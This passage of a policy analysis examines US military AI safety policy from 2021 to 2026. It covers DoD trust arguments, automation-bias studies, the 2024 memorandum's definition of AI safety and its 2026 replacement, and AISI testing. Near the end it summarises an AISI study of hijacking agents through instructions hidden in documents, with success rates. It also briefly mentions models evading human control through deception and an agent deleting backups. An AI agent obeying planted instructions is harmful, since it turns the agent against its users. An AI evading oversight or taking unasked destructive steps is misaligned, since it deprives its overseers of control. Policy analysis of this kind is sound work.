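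As early as 2021, Hicks said that operators must come to trust what AI systems tell them, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. By October 2024 she was saying that the systems must also deserve that trust. In *Remarks of Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen H. Hicks*, Hicks (2024) told a forum on responsible AI that AI will be used and effective only where it is "trusted and trustworthy".

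The fullest version of the argument is in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a CDAO briefing of 20 February 2024. One slide, "Winning Because of our Values", quotes Hicks's statement that the United States intends to win "not in spite of our values, but because of them". In the next slides, Johnson and Hanna argued that troops who know developers have reduced the risk of failure have less to worry about and can concentrate on the mission, that an assurance process removes barriers to adoption, and that companies, the public and allies gain reasons to cooperate. They also warned of "risks to not innovating fast enough", a point that became much more prominent two years later.

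### Whether faster fielding brings advantage

There is some evidence that AI speeds up military work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven targeting system with about 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army that can do this can free people for other jobs and strike before a target moves.

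Faster targeting does not guarantee victory, however. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, point to earlier technologies that disappointed their promoters. In Vietnam, the US Army built an "electronic battlefield" of sensors, which the Viet Cong defeated with fairly simple countermeasures. In the 1991 Gulf War, officials and contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Congress's auditors found that coalition aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target they destroyed. Although these cases don't show that AI will disappoint too, they show that a military can lead in a technology for years without getting the result it wanted, and that early claims about performance need checking.

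Officials also offered little public evidence about how close the race was. The 2023 strategy cites China's stated intention to field AI for military advantage, but this isn't evidence that China was about to succeed. Hicks thought the United States was ahead, with better chips, talent and allies, although she warned that the lead was never guaranteed. This matters for safety because a country that is behind, or believes it is, will find it harder to delay fielding AI for testing than a country with a lead.

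Fielding a "better" system can also conflict with fielding one "sooner". An army that fields a poor system first may lose time repairing it while its opponent learns from the mistake. So the premise about competition, though plausible, doesn't by itself favor either speed or care.

### Whether people use only what they trust

The premise about trust is correct to the extent that pilots who switch off an AI they dislike, or analysts who ignore its output, gain nothing from it. But the argument for safety also depends on users withholding trust from systems that don't deserve it. Otherwise, a defense program can get its product adopted without doing the safety work.

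Psychologists have studied both automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice despite evidence that the advice is good. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both in a military setting. Horowitz is the Pentagon official who was stressing trust in AI in early 2024.

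The survey covered about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practiced on five pictures and learned each time whether they were right. Then they identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.

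After most answers, a supposed teammate gave a recommendation, and participants could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also varied whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

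Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in the subject increased. They measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

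Some of the advice was good, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, hardly better than guessing, so they had reason to welcome help. The rise and fall in switching is therefore only indirect evidence of automation bias.

The result for the "tested" label bears more directly on the department's argument. Participants were more likely to follow a teammate described as extensively tested, by about 1.7 percentage points when the teammate was an AI. The effect was small, and it was weak among people who distrusted AI in general. The testing was fictional, and the experimenters randomized the accuracy of the advice separately from the label, so the "tested" teammate was no more accurate than the other one. Participants relied on it more because they had been told it was tested.

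Soldiers might do better than the public. In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the survey participants did so in 9.0%. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

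This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, although the model adjusts for this. They also took the test three years after the public did, by which time chatbots had become common. The result may not hold for analysts at the end of a long shift.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would mean that military education did nothing to reduce algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate distrust. The researchers meant to count only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But their analysis includes 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets with five rounds each, 44%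 of them with advice, gives about 519). The rejections therefore seem to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time with a teammate labeled "tested" and 4.6% of the time with an untested one. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of justified confidence, because cadets cared about evidence of quality rather than whether the adviser was human. Relying on the label is sensible if it is accurate, but a program office that wants its system used could gain much of the same trust by exaggerating how much testing it had done.

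Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Users of a very good system get out of the habit of checking it. A program that improves its model through testing may therefore need to put more effort into keeping users alert.

Users' distrust is an unreliable substitute for a safety rule. It gives developers much less reason to do safety work when users are enthusiastic than when they are skeptical, as many test pilots are. Leaders can also order people to use a system they don't trust.

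### How much testing is worth the delay

CDAO had advised testers in its July 2022 handout to keep testing systems after fielding, because no test can cover every situation. The 2023 strategy went further, calling for deployment times of "hours or days, not months or years". It said the department would manage risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning".

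This is good practice for software that schedules repairs, where users find a fault, engineers correct it within days, and nobody gets hurt. But users may discover a fault in a weapon only by attacking the wrong people. The strategy provides for governance adjusted to risk and for wide adoption of capabilities that succeed in "rigorous testing", but it doesn't specify which systems must finish testing before use.

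A computer can run a model on 3,000 stored images in minutes, but trials with troops take much longer. If a unit can complete two realistic missions a day with a new targeting aid, it will complete 60 in 30 days. If all 60 succeed, the zero-failure formula supports a claim of about 95% reliability. Showing 99% would take 299 missions, or five months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

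If advantage is the only goal, testers should continue as long as the faults they expect to find would do more harm than the delay. Suppose another month of tests has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault, and the fault would lose the force the equivalent of 100 days of the system's use. Testing would save an expected 10 days but delay the system by 30, so the department should field it now. If the fault would lose the force 400 days, the expected saving would be 40 days and the month of testing would be worthwhile.

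Now suppose the fault would also kill 50 civilians without affecting the campaign. The calculation stays the same, because it includes only military losses. The main limit of the argument from advantage is that it gives no reason for caution when caution would reduce military advantage overall. Hicks's remark that unsafe systems are ineffective has the same limit. A drone that attacks its own side is both unsafe and ineffective, but a targeting aid that finds nearly every enemy launcher and occasionally lists a clinic as a target may be dangerous and still militarily useful.

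### Law, ethics and alliances as separate reasons

A defender of the department could reply that advantage was never its only reason for caution. Soldiers must obey the law of war whether or not it helps them win. Many officials also think it wrong to kill civilians carelessly, and allies have their own standards.

The documents partly support this reply. The 2023 strategy commits the department to "lawful and ethical behavior" and to protecting privacy and civil liberties, without making either depend on military advantage. Johnson and Hanna's briefing lists constitutional rights and the democratic way of life among its guiding principles for assessing risk. Hicks said in October 2024 that the department was committed to "living the values we defend". These are independent reasons, and it would be unfair to dismiss them.

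Alliances appear mostly as a means to an end. In the February 2024 briefing, shared values matter to allies because they help forces operate together. The briefing also lists public trust as a benefit of assurance. Either could justify restraint, since an ally may refuse to host a system it considers reckless, but the restraint would last only as long as the value of the ally's cooperation outweighed the drawbacks.

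The documents are weakest on what to do when the reasons conflict. Johnson and Hanna acknowledged such conflicts when they wrote that responsible AI "navigates any tradeoffs", but the briefing contains no rule for settling them. Hicks denied that a choice between speed and safety was necessary, saying "It has to be both", according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*. That is a reasonable aim for a speech, but it doesn't help a program manager who has 30 days to do work that needs 150.

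The law of war prohibits commanders from deliberately attacking civilians and requires feasible precautions to spare them, but it does not set a maximum error rate for a classifier or a minimum number of trials. Within those limits, officials have to decide how much delay additional safety is worth. The argument they used most often in public was that safety brings military advantage.

### The January 2026 strategy

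Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026 and presented it three days later at a SpaceX site in Texas. The strategy keeps and strengthens the premise about competition, describing military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and saying that "speed wins". Hegseth therefore judges that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The Department of War does not define "imperfect alignment," which sounds like the AI safety field's term for a system with the wrong objectives. In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, a similar sentence directly follows a complaint about staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. Hegseth may therefore have meant imperfect agreement among offices, or a poor fit between a system and the department's needs. Whichever he meant, the instruction is to field systems sooner and tolerate more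 imperfection.

He made a serious case that committees coordinated without deciding, that older procurement methods delivered weapons years late, and that a department that never accepts failure never learns. An army that waits too long for equipment can lose soldiers for lack of it. Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

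The 2023 strategy already contained some of this, including deployments in hours or days and the goal of removing policy barriers. The new strategy does not state that it replaces the old one, and the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both as authorities. The clearest change concerns testing. CDAO presented assurance in 2023 as supporting responsible AI and helping people adopt it, whereas Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" in 2026 among the blockers to eliminate.

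Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly under the research and engineering chief. The board can waive requirements that are not set by law and send other obstacles to the deputy secretary. Hegseth said the department would now treat barriers in testing, data sharing and contracting as operational risks. Both delay and the faults that a waived test would have found are risks. The strategy doesn't require the board to compare them or publish its waivers. Congress's requirements remain in force, but much of the department's guidance on testing AI is policy rather than law, so the board can apparently waive it.

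The strategy also required CDAO to arrange with vendors to deliver the latest models to the military within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a primary criterion for buying models. Hegseth argued that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so troops should not have to use versions that are months or years old. This is partly a safety argument, since a newer model may make fewer mistakes. But it may also make different ones, so it needs its own tests. Thirty days is enough for automated tests but too short for many trials with troops, unless vendors provide the model before its release. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expects the new approach to shorten the time for testing and authorization.

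Hegseth redefined responsible AI as truthful systems used securely and within the law, which fits this program. He objected to ideological "tuning" that could distort a model's answers, and gave CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity as another primary buying criterion. Truthfulness is part of reliability, because an analyst needs correct answers. But the new definition omits defined uses, audits and the ability to switch a system off, all of which were in the 2020 principles. The strategy did not expressly repeal those principles, though it ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new directives.

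Finally, the strategy gave the acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Hegseth said the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and a commander has reason to worry about a tool that might refuse a legitimate order. Holland & Knight saw a tension between this language and the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI, and suggested that companies might need separate products for the military. Anthropic's refusal to accept the language led to its dispute with the department the following month. The instruction also narrows the reply that law, ethics and alliances supply separate reasons for caution, because it leaves the law as the only limit on use, whatever a supplier's ethical objections.

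Abou-Elias and Hartung, researchers at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, object that the department now measures success by how quickly it adopts technology and not by reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, since Hegseth also ordered CDAO to measure AI's effect on missions. But he made deployment speed a focus of the monthly reports on the main projects and did not ask for a measure of errors or accidents. Abou-Elias and Hartung also say, accurately, that the strategy lacks detailed guidance on the law of armed conflict, congressional oversight and coordination with allies, though a six-page memorandum could leave such detail to other documents.

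He also wanted future funding to depend mainly on mission impact and how much people use a system. The research on automation bias shows why usage is a poor guide to quality. Usage rises just as much when troops rely on an untrustworthy system as when they rely on a trustworthy one.

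## The 2024 memorandum's definition of AI safety and its replacement

Defense officials seldom defined "safe" when they argued that safe AI would help the United States win. The national security memorandum that Biden signed on 24 October 2024 did define AI safety, and its definition included dangers that reliability tests are not designed to find. The memorandum applied to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and every other agency that used AI in a national security system. Trump's June 2026 replacement does not define AI safety.

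### The three objectives

At nearly 40 pages, the 2024 memorandum was by far the most comprehensive statement of US national security policy on AI up to that time, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) gives its premise as the expectation that advances at the frontier of AI would soon significantly affect national security and foreign policy. The memorandum therefore focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and contained little about older, single-purpose software such as image classifiers.

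The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) set three objectives. The first was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including by attracting foreign engineers, building computing centers and protecting AI companies from spies. The second was for the government to use powerful AI for national security "with appropriate safeguards". The third was for it to work with allies and partners on international rules for AI.

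Biden wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly as well as carefully. In his memorandum, he warned that the country could lose ground to competitors if the government did not act with "responsible speed". His National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, compared the danger to having the best team and losing "because we didn't put it on the field".

### The definition term by term

Section 7 of the memorandum defines AI safety as the mechanisms by which people and organizations reduce potential "harm to individuals and society" from five sources. The definition covers AI models, the systems that contain them and the ways people use them. The memorandum does not explain the five sources, but their ordinary meanings are distinct.

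| Source of harm | Ordinary meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to do harm on purpose | A criminal has a chatbot write software that shuts down a hospital |
| Misapplication | Someone uses AI for a job it does not suit | An interrogator uses a translation model to judge whether a prisoner is lying |
| Failures | The AI does not perform as required | A classifier stops recognizing trucks in snow |
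| Accidents | An unplanned event causes harm, with or without a failed part | Two drones collide while each follows its own rules correctly |
| Unintended behavior | The AI does something its makers did not mean it to do | A software agent told to free up storage deletes the backups |

Of these, only failure is clearly about reliability. A chatbot that writes harmful software whenever a criminal asks is reliable, and making it more reliable would make it more dangerous. The translation model may meet every translation requirement.

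The definition is also wider than the one in the military's system safety standard, which counts death, injury, illness and damage to property or the environment. "Harm to society" could include widespread fake videos that lead voters to distrust genuine ones, even if the videos cause no injury or physical damage. Such harm is hard to measure, and the definition sets no limit on how much of it an agency could accept. It also describes safety as something people do, not as a property of a system, so an official could not use the definition alone to decide whether a particular system was safe enough.

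The memorandum treats malicious use of AI, such as a terrorist getting help from a model, as a safety problem. It uses a separate term, "AI security", for attacks on an AI system or theft of it, such as a spy stealing a model. The Center for AI Policy, in its objection to the renaming of the British institute, treated both kinds of attacker as security problems.

The AI safety field's main worry, a model that pursues its own aims, fits best under "unintended behavior". That term also covers a targeting aid with a coding error, and the definition does not distinguish the two. But the memorandum does borrow the definitions in Biden's 2023 executive order, including the one that mentions models able to evade human control through deception.

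Most uses of the word "safety" in the memorandum do not depend on this definition. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, wrote in Just Security's collection of expert reactions that the memorandum uses the word 45 times and repeats the phrase "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety" seven times. In that phrase, safety is something agencies must protect while they use AI, much as it is in the executive order's instruction to write the memorandum.

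### The nine risks for agencies

Section 4.2(c) required agency heads to monitor, assess and reduce nine kinds of risk from their agencies' development and use of AI. Most parts of the definition reappear among these risks under different names.

| Part of the definition | Closest risks on the agency list |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate manipulation and misuse; lack of accountability |
| Misapplication | Inappropriate use; poor performance |
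| Failures | Poor performance |
| Accidents | Risks to physical safety |
| Unintended behavior | No entry of its own; data spillage covers one case |
| Harm to society | Privacy harms; discrimination and bias; lack of transparency |

The entry on manipulation mainly concerns foreign states and others who try to make an agency's AI less accurate or extract secrets from it. It does not cover people who use AI to build a biological weapon, a danger the memorandum addressed through tests of companies' models. The entry on accountability includes overreliance as a risk that training might not prevent. According to the entry on inappropriate use, operators who don't understand a system may be unable to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09.

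The memorandum attributes poor performance to insufficient training, use outside the conditions a model was trained for, or a bad fit with the way people work. CDAO's test frameworks were meant to find these problems. A model that pursued the wrong objective very well would not obviously count as performing poorly. The memorandum's list includes a specific kind of unintended behavior, data spillage, in which a model reveals part of its training data, but it has no general entry for other kinds.

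The introduction to the list also supports this reading. It describes risks that come from "reliance on AI outputs" to inform, influence, decide or execute an agency's actions. That fits an analyst who acts on a wrong answer better than it fits a software agent that takes a harmful step by itself, although "execute" could also cover the agent.

Agencies also had to look for risks beyond the list that were specific to each use, so an office that suspected misalignment could have added it. But a program office short of time is more likely to address only the nine listed risks than to look for others. The White House told AISI to test companies' frontier models for autonomous malicious behavior, but it did not include a matching risk on the list for agencies, which might build their own systems on the same models.

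### The Framework: prohibited and high-impact uses

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a companion document released the same day, set detailed rules for agencies. It applied to all AI, old or new, that formed part of a national security system, not only to frontier models. A committee of National Security Council deputies could amend it without a new presidential memorandum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told Just Security that this was good because the rules could change with the technology.

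The Framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not, for example, track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader. Two of the nine prohibitions barred only conduct that was already unlawful, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech.

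Agencies could pursue other uses, classed as "high impact", if they took precautions. A use was high impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks to national security, rights, safety or democratic values. The Framework presumed that certain uses qualified, including AI that labels someone a suspected terrorist or identifies people in real time from biometrics alone for military action. The presumption also covered malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that could make it spread by itself. Including such software partly filled a gap in Directive 3000.09, which excludes cyber operations.

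AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons stayed under that directive and any successor. This spared weapon developers a second set of rules, but it also left the Defense Department in charge of policy for its own weapons.

### Minimum practices and waivers

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following minimum practices for high-impact AI. Staff had to write down each system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. They had to check the quality of the data, including data the system would use in operation, and test the system in a realistic setting. Where practicable, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate it. Agencies had to train operators in the system's limits, guard against overreliance, and keep monitoring the system after release.

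The agency "should not use the AI" if the tests could not confirm that a system would work as intended, or if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. CDAO's voluntary Toolkit had no comparable rule against using a system. The requirement to compare AI with the alternatives was also valuable, because the public evidence on Maven lacks that comparison.

Whether the Framework's practices were mandatory for a system depended on how the agency classified it, as Maven shows. The Framework was still formally in force when American missiles hit the school in Minab in February 2026, and its requirement to check operational data addressed the kind of fault that reportedly led to the strike. But Maven was not a weapon under Directive 3000.09, and general targeting software was not among the uses presumed to be high impact. The practices would have been mandatory only if the department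 considered Maven's output a principal basis for decisions to strike, and an official could have argued that the principal basis was the judgment of the people who reviewed the targets. Agencies had to report their high-impact systems to the National Security Advisor but not to the public, so outsiders had no easy way to learn how the department had classified Maven.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year and could renew the waiver. To do so, the officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously damage national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the National Security Advisor within three days. Departments had to publish the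 number of waivers each year. CSIS considered the waiver power a significant increase in the authority of chief AI officers. At the Defense Department, that officer was the head of CDAO, who was also responsible for speeding up the department's adoption of AI.

### Casualty estimates before a strike

One of the Framework's prohibitions applied to combat. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate how many civilians a planned strike might kill, or to identify whether civilians were present, unless they met two conditions. The system had to have undergone rigorous testing and assurance within well-defined uses and over its whole life. Trained people responsible for such estimates also had to oversee it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These conditions closely follow two of the Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles, "reliable" and "responsible" respectively.

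Suppose planners are considering strikes on 200 buildings, 20 of which have civilians inside. Their software looks for signs of people in drone video and detects civilians in 95% of occupied buildings, so it will report one of the 20 as empty. If it detects civilians in only half of the occupied buildings at night, when families are asleep indoors, it will miss ten. A unit that had tested the software only by day would have had to limit its defined use to daytime, and the Framework would have prohibited using it at night until further tests showed that it worked.

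By the zero-failure formula, testers would need 59 occupied buildings without a miss to show a 95% detection rate with 95% confidence. They would also need to know who was inside each building, which they cannot determine from the drone video. Staged exercises can provide that information, but role-players may not behave like a frightened family. After real strikes, errors are discovered only if somebody investigates.

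The second condition is harder to judge. An officer who reviews all 200 buildings in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. The Framework did not set a minimum review time or specify what the officer must see besides the software's answer.

The chief AI officer could not waive this rule, even in an emergency, because it was a prohibition rather than a minimum practice. That made it one of the firmest rules on military AI outside weapons. However, the department itself decided whether its tests were rigorous enough.

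### Nuclear decisions

The rule on nuclear weapons had no such conditions. Agencies could not remove a human "in the loop" from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The wording closely follows a commitment in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch itself to the warnings and assessments that reach the president. The rule still allowed AI in this work, such as software that sorts radar data, as long as a person took part in every critical action. But an officer who merely passed on the software's conclusion would also count as a human in the loop, so the rule gave little protection against overreliance.

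### How outside experts judged the memorandum

Civil liberties lawyers thought the prohibitions were too narrow. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected in Just Security to the rule against targeting people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights. An agency that wants to watch a protester can usually get around that rule by citing another reason.

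They were even more concerned about oversight. Toomey thought agencies would continue "policing themselves" in secret, and noted that people harmed by AI would not be notified or have a way to seek redress. Patel said the Department of Homeland Security's existing privacy and civil liberties offices had consistently failed to curb religious profiling and the compiling of intelligence reports on journalists. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, observed that the memorandum did not require agencies to report anything to Congress.

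The Framework partly answered Deeks. It required civil liberties officers to describe every waiver in the annual reports that go to Congress under a 2007 law. Patel knew of this requirement but was waiting to see whether the reports would reveal much, because such reports had often left out the important details.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses could restrict useful work. He supported responsible use but warned that China would not respect American limits, so he wanted the government to keep reviewing the lists.

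Sullivan and Hicks both had an answer to Pugh's concern. They argued that confidence in safety would let agencies move faster because, in Sullivan's words, "uncertainty breeds caution". CSIS added that government employees often avoid new technology for fear of breaking a rule they have never heard of, and that clear prohibitions and approval procedures would reassure them. According to the news site The Record, officials who briefed reporters wanted rapid adoption along with experiments to find out which missions suited which systems.

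None of this answers Toomey and Patel's question of how anyone outside an agency would know whether its safeguards worked. A defender could reply that public reviews of military AI would help enemies. That does not justify leaving all the review to the agencies, but it is a good reason to use reviewers with security clearances, such as congressional committees or the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Toomey mentioned.

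Other critics questioned the emphasis on frontier models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote in *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* that the military value of these models had largely yet to be proven. He noted that the memorandum did not cover the smaller models that run on drones. This criticism is partly out of date, since the military reportedly had a frontier model inside Maven by early 2026, though wide use does not prove that the models improve results. Bresnick's colleague Owen Daniels valued the memorandum as a signal to allies and rivals that the United States meant to develop military AI responsibly, but he was unsure that rivals would believe it.

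The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, welcomed the memorandum as a critical step. In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry cautioned against "a purely competitive approach" and called for cooperation with strategic competitors as well as allies. He also wanted compulsory safety requirements instead of voluntary commitments. Pugh's point about China is a reasonable objection to limits that only one side observes, but a weaker one to limits that both sides accept. The nuclear rule may be a limit that both accept, because CSIS thought American officials had probably raised the subject with China at talks in Geneva in May 2024.

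### The memorandum of June 2026

The 2024 memorandum lasted a little over 19 months. Trump's replacement rescinded it together with its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the Framework. The White House organized the new policy under four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available "without delay".
- Adaptation: they use commercial and open-source technology from many suppliers, and build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
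- Assurance: they ensure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that no supplier can interfere with it.
- Accountability: they may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". This description fits the rules but exaggerates the difference in aims, because Biden had also told agencies to adopt AI quickly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

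The word "safety" does not occur in the new memorandum. Its definitions are mostly of technical properties.

| Term | 2024 memorandum | 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Mechanisms that reduce harm to individuals and society from malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and unintended behavior | Not defined |
| AI security | Practices that protect AI systems from attack, theft and damage | Protections that keep AI systems confidential, intact and available |
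| Reliability | Not defined | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robustness | Not defined | Maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions |
| Steerability | Not defined | The ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives |
| Controllability | Not defined | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them |
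| AI incident response | Not defined | Preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or data loss |

The largest loss from the 2024 definition is harm to people and society. A surveillance system could be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable while an official used it to persecute someone. Trump's accountability pillar addresses such abuse by prohibiting unlawful surveillance and referring to the Constitution and the privacy of American citizens. But Biden had also explicitly committed agencies to international humanitarian and human rights law, which protects foreigners. The 2026 text refers only to "applicable laws", and it mentions reduced harm to civilians as a possible benefit of AI, not a requirement. Its instruction to choose AI that is "optimized" for its intended use retains a little of the earlier concern with misapplication.

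The specific rules matter more in practice than the definition. If the Framework is no longer in force, its bans on certain uses, its minimum practices, its published count of waivers and its condition on casualty estimates have all lapsed. For casualty estimates, that leaves planners with the general demand for testing and the law of war's requirement of feasible precautions. The new memorandum's public text has no nuclear rule either, but Congress had separately declared it US policy, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

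Much of the earlier policy also continued under other names. Agencies must still test AI, protect it from attack and review their AI policies every year. In 2024 Biden told the Defense Department and others to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness, possibly including interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, which could support much of the same work.

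Some of the additions are improvements. The 2020 "reliable" principle required tests only within a system's defined uses, whereas robustness explicitly covers conditions outside them. For example, a classifier built for deserts would have to work to some degree in snow. Steerability concerns a system's objectives, so it is closer to alignment than any single term in the 2024 definition.

### The policies due in September and October 2026

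Trump left the detailed rules to later documents. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems were to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026, and a classified annex to the main memorandum was due the same day. The committee brings together agencies that run such systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the committee's structure and the role of the director of the National Security Agency (NSA).

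The governance policy could restore some of the Framework's requirements. Trump asked for it to be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, OMB's 2025 guidance for other government systems, which also has a high-impact category with minimum practices and waivers. But the policy does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Until it takes effect, agencies have no public, government-wide replacement for the Framework, although the Defense Department's own directives and test procedures still apply.

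The defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standardized methods for testing AI in national security for White House review. The status of the methods is unclear. The submission could be classified, and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so the methods could be finished and in use without the public knowing.

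## What the AI Safety Institute was asked to test

The 2024 memorandum assigned AISI, a civilian office with no role in buying or approving military systems, to lead safety testing. Section 3.3 required AISI to test companies' frontier models for risks to public safety and national security. Agencies that wanted to use a model for national security had to evaluate it themselves.

### Two sets of tests for one model

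Biden made AISI the government's main contact for companies willing to have their frontier models tested, before or after release. AISI's unclassified tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" (roughly, how much a model can do without a person directing it). Where appropriate, they were also to cover privacy, discrimination and other risks to people's rights. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks.

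In the next paragraph of the memorandum, the White House wrote that "AISI's responsibilities do not extend to the evaluation of AI systems" that the government might use for national security. The agency considering a system was responsible for evaluating it under the Framework and its minimum practices.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to the public, and an Army intelligence unit wants to use the same model to summarize captured documents. A tester evaluating the model for the public and one evaluating it for the Army would interpret the same findings differently.

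| Finding | Meaning for the public | Meaning for the Army unit |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives useful help with making a nerve agent | A serious danger | Little bearing on its summaries |
| It refuses all questions about explosives | Reassuring | It may be useless for documents about bombs |
| It overlooks one document in 50 | A nuisance | The unit may miss a warning |
| It obeys instructions hidden in a document | A thief could make it leak a customer's email | An enemy could plant instructions in files meant for capture |

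A model could pass either set of tests and fail the other, although the fault in the last row matters to both testers. In January 2025, AISI published a study of that kind of fault, which measured how often an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The risk would matter to a military unit planning to let an agent read captured files. The strongest existing attack AISI tried against an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81% of the time.

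Section 3.3 did more to get findings to AISI than to get them from AISI to others. Agencies that ran or paid for safety tests had to share the results with AISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. AISI had to share its own findings with the developer and the National Security Advisor, but it had to share them with other agencies only "as appropriate". The section did not require the Army unit to ask for AISI's findings before using the model.

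The military may also receive a different version of a model from the one AISI tested. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often when working with classified material. That makes sense for an analyst whose job involves weapons, but the results of testing the public model's refusals do not apply to the government models.

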